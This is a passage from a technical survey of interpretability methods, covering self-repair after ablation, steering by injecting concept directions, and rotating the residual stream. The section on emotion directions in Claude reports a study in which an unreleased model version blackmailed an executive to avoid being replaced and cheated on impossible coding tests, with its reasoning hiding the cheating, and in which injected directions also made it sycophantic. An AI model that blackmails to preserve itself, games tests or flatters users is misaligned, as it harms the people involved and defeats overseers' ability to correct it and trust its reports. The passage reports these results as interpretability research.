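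They also traced some of the feed-forward response to individual neurons. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds to that output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For one head in Llama 7B, the strongest repairing neuron of the 11,008 in the final layer compensated for 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. For a head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairing neurons on more than 16 percent of tokens.

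Other heads can also increase their contribution. The best-known examples are GPT-2 small's backup name movers, which copy the right name more strongly after the main name movers are ablated. Rushing and Nanda found that these heads also copy names in ordinary text, so "backup" describes only their role in the Mary-and-John task.

### What supplies the repair

More recent experiments measure these sources separately. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, zero-ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in the Mary-and-John task and wrote the fall in logit difference as

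fall = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution that the ablation removed. R comes from suppression heads, which normally lower the score of the name the model is about to predict and lower it less after the ablation. B is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced a repair of 0.97 logits, with 0.51 from B and 0.32 from R, leaving about 0.14 for N.

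The amount of repair depended strongly on model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models at an equal loss of D = 0.5. The 410-million-parameter model recovered about 0.55, slightly more than it had lost, while the 12-billion-parameter model recovered only about 0.12. Much of the difference came from suppression, which lowered the clean logit difference by 1.1 in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so lifting it could restore more in the small model. The 70 percent repair that McGrath and colleagues measured is therefore not a general rate for language models, although the comparison is indirect because they ablated whole layers on a different task.

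Rounding a head's weights can also trigger compensation, as zeroing the head does. Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410-million-parameter model to 4 bits. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no part switches on after an ablation at all. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the verdict. They varied these neurons' signal λ from its clean value (1), through a neutral midpoint (0), to its value on the opposite statement (−1). They then fitted the contribution of each later direction to a straight line:

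contribution = own + γλ

For one neuron in Qwen2.5-7B, the contribution to the margin of the right verdict follows the line −1.79 − 1.16λ, where λ is the signal strength. The neuron lowers the margin by 2.95 in the clean run (λ = 1) and by 1.79 once the signal is neutral (λ = 0). The margin therefore recovers by 1.16, although the neuron's contribution is negative throughout. Of 81 later directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two strengths in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. If a part had stayed inactive until the signal reached some threshold, its contribution would have shown a bend at that point.

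Ahmad and colleagues propose this as the single mechanism behind self-repair, but their evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. They studied one main task and chose the directions by whether the output weights favoured or suppressed words about truth. They did repeat the test on GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a line with a negative slope.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report results that support the claim that the response is gradual. They scaled down GPT-2 small's three name movers in steps of a quarter and measured how much further harm came from ablating a typical backup head. The harm rose in nearly equal steps, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The eight backup heads together favoured the right name even in the clean run, by 0.57, and this rose to 1.68 after the full ablation. A negative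 slope therefore means only that a part contributes more as the signal weakens, and its contribution can be positive throughout.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

An ablation can also have little effect on accuracy because another part of the model was already doing the same job. Suppose two heads each add 2.0 to the logit difference, for a total of 4.0. Removing one halves the difference but leaves the right answer ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. Self-repair is zero because Δlogit equals ΔDE. Removing both heads reduces the difference to zero and accuracy to chance.

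The most useful test for the other cases is freezing, which keeps a later part's output at its value from the clean run while the ablation is in place.

| Why the effect is small | What changes after the ablation | Experiment that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| A backup head | The head contributes more to the answer | Freezing the head lowers the score further |
| Suppression or erasure eases | A part that opposed the answer opposes it less | The part's clean contribution is negative, and freezing it lowers the score further |
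| An active duplicate | The duplicate's output stays the same | Freezing it does nothing, but ablating both copies does much more harm |
| Normalisation | All surviving contributions grow by the same factor | Holding the scale at its clean value removes the repair |

Gong and colleagues used the last of these tests on the backup name movers. When they fixed every normalisation scale at its clean value, about 81 percent of the growth in the backups' ablation effect remained, so rescaling explains only a small part of it. Ahmad and colleagues attribute even less to normalisation, at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases they checked. But they replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it, which doesn't necessarily reduce the stream's norm, and they say their bound doesn't apply to deletion.

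### Unimportant, or compensated for?

If ablating a part has little effect, the part may do nothing on this input, or other parts may compensate for its loss. A large direct effect on the output supports compensation, but a small one leaves the question open, because the part may act through later heads.

Ablating several parts together can reveal that they compensate for one another. If removing head A does 0.1 units of damage, removing head B does none and removing both does 2.0, the remaining 1.9 is an interaction between them. On GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues found that removing the three name mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times the summed damage of the individual ablations. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found that ablating a group of redundant parts in transformers trained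 on small algorithmic tasks did 14 times the damage predicted from the single ablations.

The difficulty is knowing which parts to combine. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore 487,344 possible groups of three. Gong and colleagues prove that tests of single parts in the intact model can't always narrow the search. In their construction,

score = q + (1 − q)b

where q is 1 while the main part is present and 0 after its removal, and b is 1 while the backup is present. With q = 1, the score is 1 whatever b is, so ablating the backup has no effect, exactly as if it were irrelevant. With q = 0, the score equals b, and the backup carries everything.

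Their solution is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. A known backup outranked another head chosen at random 94 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent when they ranked heads by ordinary single ablation. When they instead removed 16 other groups of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, the figure fell to 40 percent, so the ranking depends on which heads they removed and not just on how much harm the removal did. The method still requires the researcher to know the main heads in advance.

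A second weakness of joint ablation is that removing many parts tends to do damage whatever their function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports an example with induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding what followed the current token last time. Across several models, ablating the five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the benefit of repetition. Ablating the wider community of connected heads in Pythia 2.8B removed 97.1 percent, but this community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Ablating an equally large set drawn from the other heads removed only 2.9 percent, which is good evidence that the community matters but doesn't show which of the 443 heads compensate when the five are ablated.

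Removing more parts also doesn't always do more harm. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced head outputs in GPT-2 small with their values from prompts containing three different names. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than replacing those of the 26 circuit heads alone. They prove that a joint effect equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more parts. 26 heads have about 67 million such subsets, and the interactions can be positive or negative.

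Freezing tests more directly whether a later change made up for the loss. Gupta and colleagues ablated retrieval heads in each Pythia model and then froze the heads that had responded most, first without the suppression heads and then with them. Three of the six models show the range of results, in logits:

| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall with nothing frozen | Fall with backups frozen | Fall with backups and suppression heads frozen |
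|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the 410-million-parameter model, the ablation alone slightly improved the score. With both groups frozen, most of the expected drop in score appeared, and the suppression heads accounted for the larger part of it. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the same experiment lowered the score by twice the contribution removed, so freezing must have done harm beyond preventing compensation. A frozen head keeps the output it computed in the intact model, and later parts process that output together with a residual stream that has changed.

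The size of the fall in logit difference also doesn't show whether a frozen part is a backup. After removing the name movers from GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues froze the eight known backups, and the logit difference fell by another 0.57. It fell by 1.36 when they froze the eight heads that a gradient-based method had ranked highest, although none was a known backup. Freezing every later part and the normalisation scale doesn't identify backups either, because the fall then equals the ablated head's direct effect by definition. The test is informative only when the researcher freezes a few chosen parts and compares the fall with the fall from freezing others.

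## Injecting a concept direction

Injection adds a direction for a concept, such as weddings or anger, to a model's state, whereas ablation removes information from it. The effect of an injection depends on how researchers build the direction and how much of it they add.

### Making a concept direction

The simplest way to find a concept direction starts with two prompts that differ in the concept and little else, such as "The soup was delicious" and "The soup was disgusting". The researcher runs the model on each, records the residual stream at the same layer and position, and subtracts one state from the other. Information common to both prompts, such as the grammar and the mention of soup, largely cancels. The remainder reflects the difference in sentiment, but also every other difference between the two adjectives, including their spelling.

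Averaging over many pairs reduces these accidental differences. If h⁺ stands for the states from texts with the concept and h⁻ for those from texts without it, the direction is

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

v = w / ‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the length of w, so that v has length 1. Suppose one pair of prompts gives the difference (5, 3) and another gives (1, 5). Their average is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). If the concept itself contributes (3, 4) to every pair, the wording added (2, −1) to the first difference and subtracted it from the other, and the average removes it.

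Averaging does not remove a difference that runs through the whole dataset. For *AXBENCH*, a benchmark for steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built each direction from 72 examples with the concept and 72 without. GPT-4o mini wrote the responses with the concept and the Gemma model under study wrote those without it, so the direction could also contain differences between the two models' writing styles.

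The choice of token position also matters. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used 200 sentence pairs and got much better results by averaging the states over all tokens than by using only the last token's state, because the concept could appear anywhere in a sentence.

Sparse autoencoders find many thousands of directions without labelled pairs. Researchers label each direction by the texts that activate it, usually with a language model's help, and can inject it like any other direction. The labels are often inaccurate. Bhalla and colleagues found that a direction labelled "references to coffee" sometimes encoded beans and coffee beans, so injecting it didn't reliably produce the word "coffee".

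### The strength of the push

With a direction v of length 1, injection changes the state to

h′ = h + αrv

where r is the typical length of the stream at the chosen layer, for instance its average over many ordinary texts, and α is the strength. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical state.

The factor r is included because normalisation makes the effect of an injection depend on the length of the stream. Adding a vector of length 10 at a right angle to the stream turns a state of length 20 by about 27 degrees, but a state of length 200 by only 3 degrees. Typical lengths also differ between models, so a reader can't judge the strength of an injection from a raw coefficient. With the factor r, an injection at α = 0.5 turns any state of typical length by about 27 degrees if v is at a right angle to it.

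Published coefficients are rarely comparable without conversion. Wu and colleagues scaled each injection by the largest value the concept reached on their test texts. Bhalla and colleagues divided the length of the whole change by the length of the original state, which works for any kind of edit. Even a relative strength is incomplete without the layers and positions where the injection was applied, because small pushes at every token of a long answer, or at several successive layers, can add up.

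### Activation addition

Before 2023, researchers had made faces smile in generated images by adding a vector to an image model's internal state. They had also found similar vectors for language models, using gradient descent or labelled datasets. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) found such a vector using only two prompts, running the model once on each.

In their best-known example, they ran GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) on "Love" and on "Hate". They recorded the residual stream just before layer 6, subtracted the "Hate" states from the "Love" states and multiplied the difference by 5. They added the result to the stream at the beginning of the prompt "I hate you because". The clean model continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", and the perturbed one with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

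Subtracting a counterpart preserved the model's capabilities better than adding a single vector. Adding "Love" by itself, even at twice the coefficient, didn't make the completions particularly loving. Subtracting the state for "Hate" helped, and so did subtracting the state for a space. Subtraction probably helps because the state at "Love" contains much that any state at that position contains. Multiplying the state by 5 or 10 magnifies this shared content unless most of it is subtracted first.

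These injections were very large by later standards. At layer 20, the difference between "Anger" and "Calm" was about as long as the residual stream vector, and the team multiplied it by 10. GPT-2 XL still wrote sentences, probably because the change applied only to the first few positions and reached the end of the prompt through attention. Adding a vector at the end of the prompt tended to break the grammar.

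Since a few striking completions are weak evidence, they also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Injecting a "weddings" vector lowered perplexity on sentences about the wedding industry to 0.875 of its clean value and left it at 0.994 on sentences about shipping. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence instead gave ratios of 0.890 and 1.132 respectively, so injection isn't equivalent to inserting an extra word. But this wasn't a fair test of prompting, because someone who wanted a model to discuss weddings wouldn't just put that word in front of a sentence.

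### How well injection steers

Wu and colleagues ran a fairer test. They took 500 concepts from a list of sparse autoencoder labels and steered two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, at two layers each. For every concept, each model answered ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. Another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any score is zero. The researchers chose the best strength on five instructions and reported results on the other five. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt asking for the concept.

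They also tested how well each method detects concepts. The detection score below is the probability that a text with the concept ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder direction chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
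| Autoencoder direction chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting beat every injected direction on average, and its lead was larger in the larger model. An answer scores zero if it gets a zero on any of the three counts, and at least 1 otherwise. An average of 0.239 therefore means that at least 76 percent of the answers steered with a difference of averages scored zero. With prompting, at least 45 percent of answers must have scored above zero.

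Directions that detected a concept well also did not always steer well. The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of averages did but steered less than half as well. Choosing autoencoder directions by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made their steering slightly worse. Some of the autoencoders' poor performance comes from their labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

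An injection strong enough to bring in the concept can damage the rest of the answer. With every method that Wu and colleagues tried, stronger injections made the model follow instructions less well. Bhalla and colleagues studied this trade-off in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B, with ten simple topics such as yoga, coffee and snow. They used 210 open-ended prompts that could fit any of the topics, such as "In ten years, I hope to have accomplished". They counted an intervention as successful if the topic word appeared within 30 tokens, and they had a language model rate the text's coherence. Its ratings correlated well with those of human readers (0.71 to 0.94).

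Injecting a difference-of-averages direction for yoga, with a change 0.6 times as long as the original state, made Gemma 2 2B name Deepak Chopra as its favourite scientist and then talk about practising yoga. When the change was 1.3 times as long as the original state, the model began a sentence about a practice session for beginners and then repeated the word "initially". In models that could follow instructions, prompting gave a better combination of success and coherence than any intervention tested. It also generally did better on harder targets, and its advantage was particularly large when the aim was to make the model write in French.

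On simple topics, the interventions that came closest to matching prompting used the model's output matrix, which produces the token scores. Changing the stream to raise the score of "yoga" produced the word in 50 to 60 percent of cases at near-normal coherence. Probes did worse, although they had perfectly distinguished test sentences with the topic from those without it. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned incidental features of their training sentences.

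These results are evidence against using injection to control a model, but not necessarily against using it to study one. A prompt changes the input and everything the model computes from it, so a successful prompt doesn't show which internal state carries the concept.

### Choosing where to inject

Injection into the whole residual stream also doesn't show which parts of the model normally carry the concept. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) choose attention heads by how strongly each one transmits a concept from the prompt to a long answer. Earlier methods mostly measured this with a single output token, which works when the concept is a name but not when it is a style.

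In one of their tasks, the concept is verse. They start with 50 pairs of prompts such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?", and collect the model's full answer to each. They then run the model on the prose prompt, patch a single head with its output from the verse prompt, and compute

score = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

where both probabilities come from the patched run. Suppose the clean run gives the verse answer a log probability of −90 and the prose answer −40, for a score of −50. If patching a head changes these to −80 and −42, the score rises to −38, so the head mediates part of the difference between the prompts. The clean score is the same for every head and can be left out when ranking them.

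After ranking all the heads, the researchers added a concept direction to the outputs of the best few percent. They tested this on Qwen, OLMo and SOLAR models of 10 to 14 billion parameters. An answer counted as a success only if a larger language model gave it top marks for verse, relevance and fluency. The method succeeded in 28 percent of cases in Qwen, 34 percent in OLMo and 46 percent in SOLAR, averaged over 120 combinations of strength and number of heads. The success rates were 17, 12 and 15 percent with heads selected by linear probes, and 17, 11 and 13 percent with random heads.

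The advantage depended on the steering method. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with their average on verse prompts, instead of adding a difference, heads selected by probes did better in Qwen, with 45 percent against 20 percent. Ranking heads by the effect of zeroing them was no better overall than choosing them at random.

The main results also come from the same prompts that the researchers used to select the heads and build the directions. On creative-writing prompts from Reddit, success at producing verse ranged from 20 to 80 percent depending on the model. Another task was to make the model more critical of a user's haiku when the user said "I love this haiku". Steering 3 percent of heads, chosen at random, could succeed every time on the original prompts, but success on a different sycophancy dataset fell to between 10 and 30 percent. For some models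 and tasks, steering all the heads worked as well as steering the selected ones. Ranking heads by mediation can therefore identify those that transmit a concept even when steering the model doesn't require finding them.

### Emotion directions in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied what Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 does with and without injection. They had the model write 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions, each about a character experiencing that emotion. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its states for each emotion from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the mean over all emotions from each emotion's average. They also removed the directions along which the model's states vary most on emotionally neutral text, to reduce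 the influence of content unrelated to emotion.

In an experiment on preferences, the model chose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The more strongly the "blissful" direction was active when the model read about an activity, the higher the activity's rating tended to be (r = 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74. The researchers then injected a direction at strength 0.5 while the model read half of the activities. Injecting "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and injecting "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with its rival would then win 77 percent of comparisons with "blissful" injected and 15 percent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the correlation between a direction's activity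 and the ratings without injection closely predicted how injecting that direction changed the ratings (r = 0.85).

In a second experiment, the model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that another system would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without injection, it blackmailed him in 22 percent of runs. Small injections changed this a great deal:

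| Direction | Added at strength 0.05 | Subtracted at strength 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72 percent | 0 percent |
| "Calm" | 0 percent | 66 percent |

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this was an earlier, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the released model rarely behaves this way. Sofroniew and colleagues say that the released model too often recognised the scenario as a test.

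They found a similar pattern in seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. As they increased the strength of "desperate" from −0.1 to 0.1, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one example with added desperation, the model's written reasoning stayed composed and showed no sign of the injected emotion while the model built a solution that worked only on the test cases.

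Injecting "calm" reduced blackmail and cheating but made the model more sycophantic. Injecting "happy" or "loving" also increased sycophancy, while subtracting these directions made the model less sycophantic but harsher. In one conversation, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. The clean model politely disagreed, but with "loving" added at a strength of 0.1, it suggested that the user might have "extraordinary intuition". Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of these effects shows that the model feels anything.

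### What an injection can support

If injecting a "desperate" direction makes a model blackmail someone, the experiment shows that the direction can produce blackmail. It does not directly test whether the model represents desperation by this direction, or whether the model relies on this direction when it blackmails someone without any intervention.

Even that claim requires showing that the effect exceeds that of random directions of equal length, appears at strengths that leave the output coherent, and carries over to prompts that weren't used to make the direction or choose its strength. The sycophancy results from Sankaranarayanan and colleagues show how much of an effect can be lost on new prompts. In the blackmail scenario, Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the rise under "desperate" is not a general effect of adding emotion, or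 of adding negative emotion.

To show that the model represents a concept by a direction, researchers also have to measure the state's component along that direction in clean runs. It should be large when new texts involve the concept, even if they never name it, and small when they only share its vocabulary. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude messages from a user who had taken a painkiller, varying only the dose. The "afraid" direction became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels. Wu and colleagues tested for false positives with texts that used a word related to the concept in an unrelated sense.

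A classifier can be accurate on held-out examples without having learned the intended concept. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier on artificial dialogues to identify a character's emotion even when the character was hiding it or talking about something else. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7 percent by chance. But the passages that activated it most in a large collection of ordinary documents had little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the artificial dialogues.

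A successful injection is also poor evidence about representation because very different directions can produce the same behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues compared edits that all made models mention the same topic. Edits based on the output matrix were nearly at right angles to those based on sparse autoencoders. An edit based on the output matrix can raise the score of "yoga" almost directly, without the rest of the model representing yoga as the subject. A concept may also have no single direction. In Claude, the directions for the current speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those for the other party's emotion.

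If the model uses the direction when it shows the behaviour without injection, the direction should be more active in clean runs that lead to the behaviour, before it occurs, than in those that don't. Lowering this activity to the level found in the other runs should then make the behaviour less common. The size of the natural difference also matters. If runs with and without blackmail normally differ by 0.01r along the direction, a large effect from injecting 0.05r doesn't explain why some of them end in blackmail.

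Sankaranarayanan and colleagues come close to such a test for verse, because they patch in values that the heads take on real prompts. But those prompts explicitly ask for verse, so the experiment examines how the model follows an instruction, not why it might choose verse without being asked.

Sofroniew and colleagues have some of the evidence for desperation's role in blackmail. They wrote six versions of the blackmail scenario and ran each 50 times. The "desperate" direction tended to be more active in the versions that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its answer. But six versions are few, and they differed in more than the desperation they evoked. Subtracting the direction eliminated blackmail, but subtraction at a fixed strength can push the state well below its ordinary level of desperation. Adding calm also eliminated blackmail, but calm could do this whatever the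 cause of the blackmail. A more direct test would set the "desperate" component in each run to its average from runs without blackmail, leave the rest of the state unchanged, and measure how much of the original 22 percent blackmail rate remained.

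## Rotating the residual stream

Researchers use the word "rotation" for three largely unrelated operations on the residual stream. Turning the state in a random direction tests how much later layers depend on its direction. Turning it towards a concept is an alternative to injecting the concept. Rotating the axes that describe the state, without changing the state itself, can help find the part that carries a particular piece of information.

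### Turning and scaling by equal amounts

One can test whether direction matters more than length by rotating the residual stream state in some runs, rescaling it in others, and comparing the damage. The comparison is unfair if one change is much larger than the other, such as doubling the state's length in one run and rotating it by one degree in another. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) therefore matched the two changes by δ, the distance between the original and perturbed states.

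Multiplying a state h by a factor k moves it by |1 − k| times its length. Turning it by an angle θ moves it a straight-line distance of ‖h‖√(2(1 − cos θ)). Setting both distances equal to δ gives

k = 1 ± δ/‖h‖

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²))

For a state of length 20, a displacement of 5 gives a scaling factor of 0.75 or 1.25 and an angle of about 14.4 degrees. A displacement of 1 gives a factor of 0.95 or 1.05 and an angle of about 2.9 degrees. Vardhan and Teja chose at random between stretching and shrinking, and turned each state towards a random direction at right angles to it.

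They perturbed Pythia 410M at every token position in layers 8 to 15 of its 24 layers, where states are typically 15 to 25 units long. They measured the loss, the average negative log probability of the correct next token, on 281 sentences. At a displacement of 1 unit, turning raised the loss by 0.368 nats and scaling raised it by 0.009, a ratio of 42.9 when calculated from unrounded values. The ratio shrank at larger displacements, partly because the damage from turning was leveling off. The loss was 4.1 without any perturbation, and turning by 10 units raised it to 11.2, slightly worse than guessing uniformly among the model's roughly 50,000 tokens.

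Much of the difference between turning and scaling comes from normalisation. It removes the change in length, so the next block gets the same input from a scaled state as from the original. The block then adds its usual output to a stream of the wrong length. Suppose the stream has length 20 and the block adds an output of length 5 at right angles to it. The sum normally points 14.0 degrees away from the old direction, but the angle is 11.3 degrees if the stream has been stretched to 25 and 18.4 degrees if it has been shrunk to 15. Scaling by 5 units therefore causes an error in direction of about 3 or 4 degrees after the block, whereas turning by 5 units causes an error of 14.4 degrees immediately. The two displacements also grow by different amounts. With δ at 5, the turned states ended up 123.8 units from their clean values at the final layer, and the scaled states 38.9.

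Scaling did more harm on a test of grammar. Vardhan and Teja gave the model 200 sentence pairs, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and counted how often it assigned the higher probability to the grammatical sentence. The unperturbed model did so for 89.5 percent of pairs.

| Displacement | Rise in loss: scaling | Rise in loss: turning | Agreement accuracy: scaling | Agreement accuracy: turning |
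|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 69.1 percent | 87.9 percent |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 56.0 percent | 77.1 percent |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 53.5 percent | 67.4 percent |

Rotating the residual stream by 5 units increased the model's perplexity by a factor of more than 40 but lowered its accuracy on agreement by only 1.6 points. Accuracy can fall so little because the agreement test compares two nearly identical sentences, and damage common to both cancels out. Perplexity reflects all of the damage.

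The reason scaling hurts agreement so much is less clear. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the length of a token's state carries information about the word's place in the sentence, because tokens deeper in the grammatical tree tend to have longer states. But the correlation is only 0.142, so depth accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in length. Random scaling reduced the correlation to 0.036, but it would reduce any correlation with length, whether or not the model used it.

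Vardhan and Teja also investigated how the damage spreads by substituting clean values into a perturbed run. Clean attention outputs undid 28.4 percent of the damage from turning and 15.2 percent of the damage from scaling. Clean normalisation outputs undid 13.7 and 29.9 percent respectively. They conclude that turning acts largely through attention and scaling partly through normalisation.

That conclusion is doubtful, however, because the two repairs overlap. Attention and feed-forward blocks both read normalised values, so restoring the clean normalised values in layers 8 to 15 makes every block in those layers, including attention, produce its clean output. For rotation, this fuller repair recovered less than repairing attention alone. The feed-forward blocks may have been partly counteracting the rotation when they received the perturbed state, a form of self-repair that clean inputs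 would prevent. Either way, most of the damage must have passed directly along the residual stream to the layers after 15.

Turning also affected loss more than scaling did in Pythia 1.4B, where the ratio was 24.4 at a displacement of 5, and in OPT-1.3B, where it was 32.7 at a displacement of 2. In TinyLlama 1.1B, however, small amounts of scaling did about five times as much damage as turning. TinyLlama uses RMSNorm, the kind of normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean, and Vardhan and Teja suspect that this explains the difference. One model is weak evidence for that, since TinyLlama differs from the others in more than its normalisation, and both kinds of normalisation discard length. If TinyLlama's states are much shorter than Pythia's, shrinking one by the same displacement could nearly erase it.

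### Scrambling part of the state

Larger models that use RMSNorm have also proved more sensitive to direction than to length. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, tested ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Guda split each state into parts before perturbing it. One part lies along the output-matrix row for the token the model is about to predict. Another lies in the small subspace where the states of different prompts vary most, which typically has about four dimensions on prompts with one-word answers. Guda then removed a second, slightly larger set of such directions and called what was left the complement. It spans thousands of dimensions, each with little direct influence on the next token's score.

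At a layer about one eighth of the way through each model, Guda scrambled the complement by shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which keeps its length the same. This moved the next-token distribution by an average of 2.8 nats of KL divergence, ranging from 1.0 to 7.2 across the models. Halving the complement's length without changing its direction moved the distribution by 0.047 nats, about 60 times less.

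Scrambling a vector's direction moves it further than halving its length does. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a scrambled vector ends up almost at right angles to the original, so it moves by about 1.4 times its length, compared with 0.5 times for halving. KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small displacement, so the difference in size would account for a factor of 8 and leave a factor of 7 or 8, although this rule is unreliable for a change as large as scrambling. The experiment supports the claim that direction matters more than length, but the gap is smaller than the factor of 60 suggests.

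Guda also had the models continue 84 varied prompts. After scrambling the complement, only 6.1 percent of the outputs were identical to the clean ones, compared with 38.8 percent after halving it. Most of the changed outputs were still coherent, and only 2.5 percent of the continuations after scrambling broke down. The outputs probably stayed coherent partly because Guda changed the state at a single position, so later tokens could still draw on undamaged states elsewhere in the prompt.

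Rotating the small subspace at the same early layer had much less effect. It turned the component by about 102 degrees on average but moved the output by only 0.052 nats. By the second-last layer, the component was within 2 degrees of its clean direction in all seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Of the three mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, Mixtral and GPT-OSS 120B recovered less and were still more than 4 degrees away. On more varied prompts, GPT-OSS 120B was about 30 degrees away.

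This recovery can happen without the later layers correcting anything. Suppose the component has length 1 at the early layer, so a turn of 102 degrees moves it by about 1.55. If later layers add 50 units in the subspace, exactly as they do in the clean run, the perturbed and clean components end up less than 2 degrees apart. The original error is still there, but it is small compared with what the later layers added. Detecting an active correction requires measuring whether the later layers' contributions changed, as in the experiments on self-repair.

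Guda moved the perturbation to a layer about 70 percent of the way through the model and repeated it at every generated token, to leave less room for recovery. Rotating the 12 directions along which prompts differed most changed the first token for 64 percent of prompts. It also changed the type of response in 42.3 percent of outputs, for example from a story to advice about writing. Rotating the next 16 directions changed the first token for 28.2 percent of prompts and the type of response in 8.8 percent of outputs. The type of response usually stayed the same, but the content diverged after several tokens. Rotating a random set of 12 directions changed the type of response in 1.5 percent of outputs.

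Guda also rotated the directions along which the complement changes most from one generated token to the next (64 of them in nine of the ten models). The text broke down in 92.3 percent of outputs, compared with 4 to 9 percent for the subspaces chosen by how much prompts vary along them. A subspace may therefore be essential for producing the next token even if it has little direct influence on that token's score.

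### Turning the state towards a concept

A random rotation can show that direction matters without showing what any direction represents. In the method that Vu and Nguyen call Angular Steering, the experimenter chooses a plane that contains a concept direction, for instance one for anger, and turns the state within that plane. Let b₁ be the anger direction and b₂ a second direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. The part of the state that lies in the plane is

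p = (h·b₁)b₁ + (h·b₂)b₂

and the state after turning it to an angle θ from the anger direction is

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

The first two terms leave the component outside the plane unchanged. The last term adds back an in-plane component with the original length at the new angle θ. Setting θ to the current angle plus φ instead rotates the in-plane component by a fixed amount φ.

With b₁ = (1, 0, 0) as the anger direction and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), the state (3, 4, 12) has length 13. Its in-plane part, (3, 4), has length 5 and lies 53 degrees from anger. Rotating to θ = 0 gives (5, 0, 12), which still has length 13. This moves the whole state from 77 to 67 degrees from the anger direction, and no rotation in this plane can bring it closer, because most of its length lies outside the plane. Rotating to θ = 180 degrees gives (−5, 0, 12).

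Turning to a set angle also discards information. The state (−3, 4, 12), which points away from anger, becomes (5, 0, 12) as well. Turning by a fixed amount keeps the two states distinct, because the opposite turn would restore both.

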